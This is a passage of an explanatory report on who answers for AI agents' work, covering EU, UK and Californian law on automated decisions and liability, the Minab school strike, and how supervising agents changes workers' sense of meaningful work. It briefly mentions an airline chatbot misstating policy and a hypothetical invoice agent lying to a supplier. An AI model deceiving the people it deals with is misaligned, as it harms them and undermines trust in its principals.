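These duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

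The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk even then, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list. The program that scores job applicants' recorded interviews would count as high-risk, so the employer using it would need overseers who understand where the scores go wrong and can disregard them. Lawyers have not settled whether writing a detailed mandate can modify a high-risk system so substantially that the law treats the deployer as a provider too, and Baum and colleagues leave the question open. If a mandate can do this, careful supervisors could perversely take on more legal duties than careless ones.

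### When human involvement counts

Data protection law already distinguishes real from nominal human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises, generally with safeguards that include the right to have a person step in and to contest the decision.

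Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and the person responsible must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Approval by an employee of the lender therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

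The UK put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxes the rules by letting organisations make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the standard may change.

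These laws depend on whether a person was involved in a particular decision, which suits the job applicant better than the accounts manager. Someone who sets the rules in January and inspects the results in February has not taken part in rejecting an applicant between those dates. Even if such oversight in advance is good supervision, the law may still treat the decision as solely automated, and the company would then have to provide the safeguards as well. The laws also protect only living individuals, so a self-employed plumber whose invoice the agent holds might have rights under them, but a limited company does not.

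### Who pays

Courts have been unreceptive to the argument that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

California has written the same principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. If an invoice agent lied to a Californian supplier, the wholesale company could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But the law keeps other defences, such as causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the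 lie, which is close to Matthias's original argument for a responsibility gap, and the courts would have to decide whether that defence succeeds.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids the question of foresight by not requiring fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers generally remain liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it came from a software update under their control.

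The Directive would help someone injured by an AI-controlled machine, but not the Irish branch. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of non-professional data. A company that loses €200,000 would have to claim under its contract with the developer, which may limit damages, or sue for negligence. Rejected job applicants could not claim under the Directive either, because it does not cover discrimination alone.

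The company still owes the supplier the price of the goods, whichever of the four parties made the mistake. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for what their staff do at work, so the accounts manager will seldom have to pay personally and more often risks damage to their career.

### Passengers and drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility away from the person who sets the goal. In a car approved as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car keeps meeting the legal standard. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has further duties, and people who only enter a destination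 are passengers.

The user-in-charge still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and respond to a valid request to take over. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims of a crash the car caused while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Someone who tells an agent whom to pay should bear responsibility for its work, while someone who tells a car where to go should not, because they control different things. The passenger does not write the car's rules and could not improve its driving by inspecting last month's journeys. A public authority has defined safe driving by the standard of careful and competent human drivers, and has tested the car against it. Nobody has done this for the invoice agent. The company sets the agent's mandate and decides which payments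 to give it. If a regulator certified accounting agents for a standard task, it would make sense to move responsibility for the method to the developer. The company would still answer for choosing the task and for any limits it added.

### The Minab strike

The hardest cases are when a person formally decides but has very little time. In February 2026, at the start of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, helped the U.S. military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of at least one every 87 seconds, although it isn't public how many people shared the decisions or how long they spent on the school strike.

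Press reports citing U.S. officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

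Even if a human made the final decision, that fact alone does little to establish who was to blame. DiNapoli objects that talk of a human in the loop draws attention away from the people involved earlier in the process. If the press reports are right, much of the failure occurred at those earlier stages, when someone did not update the information about the building or act on a warning. An officer who approved the target from an out-of-date file may have had no way to know it was a school. Blaming that officer alone would create another moral crumple zone, while blaming "the AI" would shield whoever was responsible for the file and whoever set a pace too fast for anyone to check it.

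The AI Act would not apply, since it excludes military systems. U.S. Army doctrine is more relevant because under it commanders cannot delegate responsibility. Under Kiener's account, those who ordered and carried out the strike are also answerable whatever the investigation finds, because they caused the deaths and were obliged to guard against killing civilians. The families have a claim to an explanation even before the evidence shows whether anyone is to blame, and that claim is unmet while the investigation remains unpublished.

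## How workers see their work and themselves

When the wholesale company introduced its invoice agent, the clerks' jobs changed more than the accounts manager's. The manager already decided what the company wanted and answered for the payments. The clerks had handled the method, which meant matching invoices to orders, working out why a supplier had overcharged, and knowing whom to phone about it. The agent now does most of this, while the clerks settle the cases it refers to them and check samples of its work. They may be as busy and as well paid as before and still feel that they have lost something.

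### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call one such loss an achievement gap. Smids, Berkers and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employers have a Duty of Beneficence to Design for Meaningful Work* that this gap occurs when technology undermines workers' opportunities to achieve something. It is the mirror image of a responsibility gap, in that something good happens but the people involved contributed too little to deserve much credit for it.

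Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person's own actions produced it, how much effort or training it took, and whether the person chose to do it. A clerk who spends two days tracing a duplicate payment through old records does well on at least the first three. If an AI agent finds the same duplicate in a minute, the company gets the same money back, but the clerk has done almost nothing to recover it.

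People who direct machines keep more of the credit. An engineer who designs a car can be proud of it even if robots assemble it. But Danaher and Nyholm argue that this credit weakens too when the machine works out its own method. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers built it but did not think of its winning moves. Similarly, the accounts manager can take credit for a good mandate, but not for a clever way of matching invoices that the agent found.

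This shows that some achievements disappear, but not that workers have fewer achievements overall. A clerk who no longer matches invoices might work out a fairer way to pay small suppliers, which is arguably a greater achievement than matching another thousand invoices correctly. But someone has to give the clerk that job. Danaher and Nyholm fear that automation will leave the creative and supervisory work to a few people, which could easily happen in a department with one manager and five clerks.

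### The components of meaningful work

Achievement is only part of what people value in a job. Smids and colleagues describe five dimensions of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, having good relationships with colleagues, using and developing skills, having some say in how to do the work, and gaining self-esteem and recognition. People weigh these differently, so a change that suits one worker can make another unhappy.

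Sarah Bankins, Paul Formosa and their colleagues use a similar list of dimensions in *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026), including "task integrity", which is roughly the chance to complete a whole piece of work instead of a fragment. They also point out that the dimensions affect one another. A clerk who gets less practice may also lose colleagues' respect, but may mind the lost practice less if they gain more say over the work.

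For the clerks, supervising an agent could change each of Smids and colleagues' five dimensions for better or worse:

| Dimension | What supervising can add | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Time to find out why small suppliers wait so long for payment, and to propose a remedy | The sight of a job carried through from invoice to payment |
| Skill | Practice in writing instructions, designing tests and investigating odd cases | Daily practice in matching invoices, and the pleasure of being good at it |
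| Autonomy | A say in what the agent does and when it must stop | The choice of how to do the work and in what order |
| Relationships | More time for suppliers and colleagues when a case needs a conversation | The small questions that clerks used to ask one another |
| Recognition | Responsibility for far more work than one person could do | Visible evidence of what each clerk contributed |

### Engineers who miss the craft and engineers who don't

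Software engineers have had the most experience of this change. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. On average, the staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them about 50% more productive. The transcripts also show people handing over more, as the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 10 per session in February to 21 in August, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

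The interviewees disagreed about whether this was a loss. One, who had been programming for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another found a day of prompting Claude neither fun nor fulfilling. A third had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited instead, and had found that they enjoyed the result of writing code more than the writing. Some felt both ways, including an engineer who missed being absorbed in reworking code by hand but would "gladly give that up" to get more done.

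Anthropic concludes that people's reactions seem to depend on which part of the job they found most meaningful. This is plausible, but the third engineer only learned which part that was after the work had changed. An employer who asks staff beforehand what they would miss may therefore get unreliable answers.

Supervising Claude also broadened people's work. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and engineers who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces. Some people's relationships with colleagues suffered. One person now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together.

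Anthropic's staff had reasons to sound positive, since their employer makes Claude and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. The staff had also kept much of the skilled work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some deliberately kept the tasks that excited them. On average, they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Claude has since taken over most of the company's coding, so the engineers who missed coding in 2025 have probably lost more of it now.

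Other workers may not get to choose what they keep. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) reports that people prefer to delegate tasks they find pointless. But Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) that tasks that give workers a sense of agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. The finding is tentative because they surveyed workers and developers about 171 tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131. If the finding is right, a company that automates whatever AI can do will often take away the work its staff like best.

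Letting staff choose has a risk too, because workers in the first of these studies also thought the pointless tasks needed less oversight. A clerk may find it tedious to compare old and new bank details, but a mistake there could cost the company more money than a year of mismatched invoices would.

### Changes in professional identity

In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. Twelve of them later commented on the findings. All ten software engineers described both a disruption of their identity as craftspeople and a loss of meaning or satisfaction. One of the three architects reported each of these. One of the three testers reported the loss of meaning or satisfaction, but none reported the disruption of identity. None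 of the five senior managers reported either.

Alami and colleagues suggest that people lose the most when AI takes over the activities through which they exercise their expertise. The engineers had defined themselves by writing code. One engineer said that this was "sort of who I was", and described now prompting an AI and reading what it wrote. The testers had always judged other people's work, and one liked how AI found gaps in her tests. An architect complained of having become "a prompt monkey" but was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes.

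Few of the people interviewed opposed AI, so the company could easily have missed these losses if it had looked only at how many people used it. The counts show how common an experience was but don't measure how bad it was. A person counted if they mentioned a problem once, and the interviewers asked directly about concerns and about being responsible for code the interviewees had not written. Nineteen of the 21 had at least ten years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about people who have never worked without AI.

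*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* gives a rough comparison of programmers' work with and without AI. Its 48 programmers rated 26 statements on a five-point scale, once for each way of working. Agreement that they entered a state of deep focus averaged 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Agreement that they talked through technical problems with colleagues averaged 4.00 without AI and 3.06 with it. Ratings of purpose differed less. Agreement that they solved problems that matter to users or a project averaged 4.31 without AI and 4.00 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

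Across all the statements, with the negative ones reverse-scored, AI lowered the average rating by 0.64 points among people with at least five years' experience and by 0.10 among the rest. The experienced programmers may have had more to lose. They may also remember the old way of working fondly, since about half of the gap came from their higher ratings of programming without AI. Nine people who had never programmed with AI expected a drop of 1.27 points, while users reported a drop of 0.48. Some of the pessimism may therefore fade with use, although people who dislike AI may also avoid trying it.

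The programmers agreed to about the same extent with and without AI that they wrote large blocks of original code from scratch. This is surprising if AI was writing much of the code. Some may count code that an AI wrote at their direction as their own, which would protect their sense of achievement.

Developers who spend their days checking an AI's code may also feel demoted, even if checking is now the most important thing they do. Their work is much like a tester's, and *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, many of whom saw testers as second-class citizens who struggled for recognition. This may be less of a problem in accounting, where auditors check other people's work and have a respected profession of their own.

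### Motivation after working with AI

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes at work more easily than interviews and surveys can. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it.

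In experiments reported by Fortune (2025), people did better work with AI, but when they went on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. They had used a chatbot for short writing tasks, so the experiments don't show how it feels to supervise agents for a year.

The result is still a problem for a company that wants its clerks to process some invoices by hand to keep their skills, because after a morning with the agent they may find this duller than they used to. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose that employers design more engaging tasks for people to do alone. Practice on difficult old invoices might be more engaging, especially if the clerks discussed their answers.

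A longer study suggests that discontent can grow without lowering average ratings. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* summarises the study, in which Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% reported that AI had improved their productivity. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI had worsened their mental load, the feedback on their work or their absorption in it rose from 14% to 27%. Of the three average ratings, only the one for feedback changed clearly, and it improved.

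### Manager or exception handler

Supervising agents might amount to a promotion. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly described themselves as managers of AI agents. The chief executive of Daytona, a 30-person start-up, says in Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots — Without Getting Manager Pay* that each of its 16 engineers oversees about five agents and none writes code any more. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that such engineers are more than managers, because they design the process by which agents produce software and are responsible for its technical quality.

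The opposite interpretation is that workers have become what industry analyst Ian Jacobs calls a "human exception queue" in destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored*. Software handles the easy cases, which used to give people rhythm and breathing room, and leaves them the hard ones all day. Suppose one invoice in 20 is difficult. A clerk who processed 80 invoices a day used to get four difficult ones, spread among easy ones. If each difficult invoice takes 20 minutes, the clerk can now fill a seven-hour day with 21 of them, many involving an annoyed supplier.

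Jacobs compares this to the ideas of Frederick Taylor, the efficiency expert who broke work into parts, measured each part, and moved control over the method from workers to their managers. With AI agents, that control moves to software, while dashboards and automatic scoring measure the people who remain. His column is an opinion piece without data, but it describes a real possibility.

Entrepreneur reports that more people are taking on the work of managing AI agents without a raise or a new title. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux, went into software to build things, but much of the job now consists of choosing models, giving them context and rules, checking their work and fitting the pieces together. Khenine also manages people and says managing agents can be more demanding. But agents have also helped Khenine start a company alone, which would have been "10 times harder" before.

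The same technology can leave some workers with fewer choices while helping others in the same building make better decisions. Smids and colleagues draw on research in eight Dutch warehouses, including interviews with eight workers and 15 supervisors, and on other studies. In many warehouses, order pickers used to choose their own route from a list of items. Now a voice in a headset directs them to each shelf, and one seller of the technology advertises that a newcomer can work alone in less than a day. Team leaders used data from the warehouse systems to make better decisions and had more time to coach their staff.

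Three conditions seem to separate the team leaders from the pickers, and probably managers of agents from exception handlers. One is who sets the goals. A clerk who notices that half the week's disputes involve split deliveries, and rewrites the mandate to cover them, is helping to manage the agent. If the clerk can only clear disputes one by one, the agent in effect determines what the clerk does next.

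How closely an employer measures its workers also matters. Smids and colleagues cite reports that some Amazon warehouses have shown workers a green, orange or red light for their pace. The Danish company rated its staff's use of AI on a five-level scale, which made some of them anxious. One test manager thought people were adopting AI partly because they feared losing their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research, similarly suggests that people tend to be more motivated when they can decide how to use AI than when they are constrained by rigid workflows or automatic evaluation.

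The third condition is whether the worker can refuse or redirect the agent. An order picker cannot tell the voice system that another route would be quicker. A clerk who can reject the agent's proposals, stop the agent and have its instructions changed has more control than many human managers have over their staff. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), most IT workers expected to keep or increase their autonomy because they would control the AI, while half of the healthcare workers expected to lose some because AI would make decisions for them.

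None of these studies experimentally varied the three conditions for people who supervise agents. The team leaders also already had more education and authority than the pickers, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much each condition matters.

### Pride, guilt and responsibility

One engineer at Anthropic used Claude to build a complex interface, far outside their usual work. The surprised designers asked whether the engineer had built it, and the engineer said that Claude had, adding, "I just prompted it." This was honest but perhaps too modest, since the engineer had worked through several rounds with Claude. Supervisors can reasonably take pride in their own contributions, such as choosing a worthwhile goal, rejecting a mediocre draft or noticing an error that everyone else missed.

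Such contributions are easy to overlook. If a clerk stops a false invoice, the company's accounts show nothing unusual, while the agent's 4,000 payments appear in every monthly report. Part of the achievement gap may therefore come from a lack of recognition, which an employer can correct by recording what the supervisors did.

None of these studies measured guilt. The nearest evidence is what Alami and colleagues call accountability anxiety, which all ten engineers in their study in Denmark described. One had no idea how to connect a piece of code to two different phone systems and was relieved that Claude could propose a solution, but then worried: "Can I stand behind it?" AI reduced this engineer's workload but increased their fear of doing something wrong.

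A supervisor might feel guilty about taking credit for the agent's work. This guilt is deserved only if the supervisor has misled someone, and saying who did what should remove it. But *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* describes an emerging penalty for using AI in creative jobs, which gives people a reason to hide their use of it.

Guilt about harm is different. A manager who signed a payment run without reading it has good reason to feel guilty if the money goes to a fraudster. A manager who took every reasonable precaution has no such reason, but may still feel something like the regret of a lorry driver who harms someone through no fault of his own.

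Accepting responsibility for the work might give people a new professional identity to replace the old one. Some of the Danish company's staff were trying this. One described the job as "delivering software, not delivering code", and others saw themselves as responsible for protecting the system's overall design. There is precedent in engineering, where a senior engineer may sign for a bridge without having drawn every part of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome.

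In that research, however, the people who were accountable also took part in the decisions. The Danish engineers were accountable for code they did not fully understand, and some responded by reading it line by line, which tired them. Responsibility can probably sustain people's identity only if they have the time and knowledge to meet it. One engineer at Anthropic expected to be accountable one day for "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Being accountable for five could be a demanding and satisfying job, but with 100 the engineer might know too little about the work to take pride in it.

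Accepting responsibility may make people answerable for an agent's work, as Kiener argues, but it cannot earn them credit for it. A new identity may also fail to bring back the enjoyment of the old work. When asked how he coped with the extra mental burden, one Danish engineer said that he didn't: "I just keep going."

### What employers can change

Smids and colleagues argue that employers have a duty, limited by cost, to design for meaningful work when they introduce AI. They accept that warehouses can seldom afford to let pickers return to paper lists, because voice instructions are so much more productive. But some warehouses use a self-driving cart that leads the picker to each item and displays what to take. The cart demands less concentration than voice instructions and leaves more chances to talk to colleagues. They conclude that the employer ought to choose the cart if it is as productive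 as voice instructions.

By the same reasoning, the wholesale company doesn't have to give its clerks back their 4,000 invoices, but it should look for arrangements that cost little and give them better jobs. It could make each clerk responsible for a group of suppliers instead of having all five draw cases from one queue. Each clerk would then see disputes through to payment, get to know the people involved, and notice when the agent was treating one of them badly. The clerks could also draft revisions to the mandate for their own suppliers, and the manager would decide between revisions that conflict.

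The timing of people's involvement also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that passive participation in the early stages of creative work can reduce satisfaction and quality, and that stronger writers may suffer more when they are left out. Although handling invoices is not creative writing, a new kind of dispute calls for some invention, so a clerk could propose how to settle the first few before the agent takes over the rest.

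Alami and colleagues recommend that companies recognise checking as real work and stop linking expectations about AI use to individual metrics. For the wholesale company, this would mean giving clerks enough time to check and considering the errors they prevent when it decides on pay and titles. It could also have a senior clerk and a new one discuss difficult cases for an hour a week, which would replace some of the questions clerks now ask the agent.

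Employers can also leave room for job crafting, in which workers reshape their own tasks and relationships. Some of the Dutch warehouses trained interested workers to fix technical problems with the robots. Another locked its pickers out of the robot's service menu for efficiency and managerial control. A clerk who enjoys programming might take over the tests for the agent, if the company allowed it.

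The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect. Smids and colleagues cite analyses of many studies that link meaningful work to greater commitment, better health and better self-rated performance, but healthy and committed people may also find their work more meaningful. Alami and colleagues say their own proposals still need testing. An employer could test one of them by giving half its clerks their own suppliers for six months, then comparing the two groups' resignations, the share of planted errors they catch and their anonymous answers about their work. A company with 500 clerks could learn a good deal from this, but results from only five clerks would mean very little.
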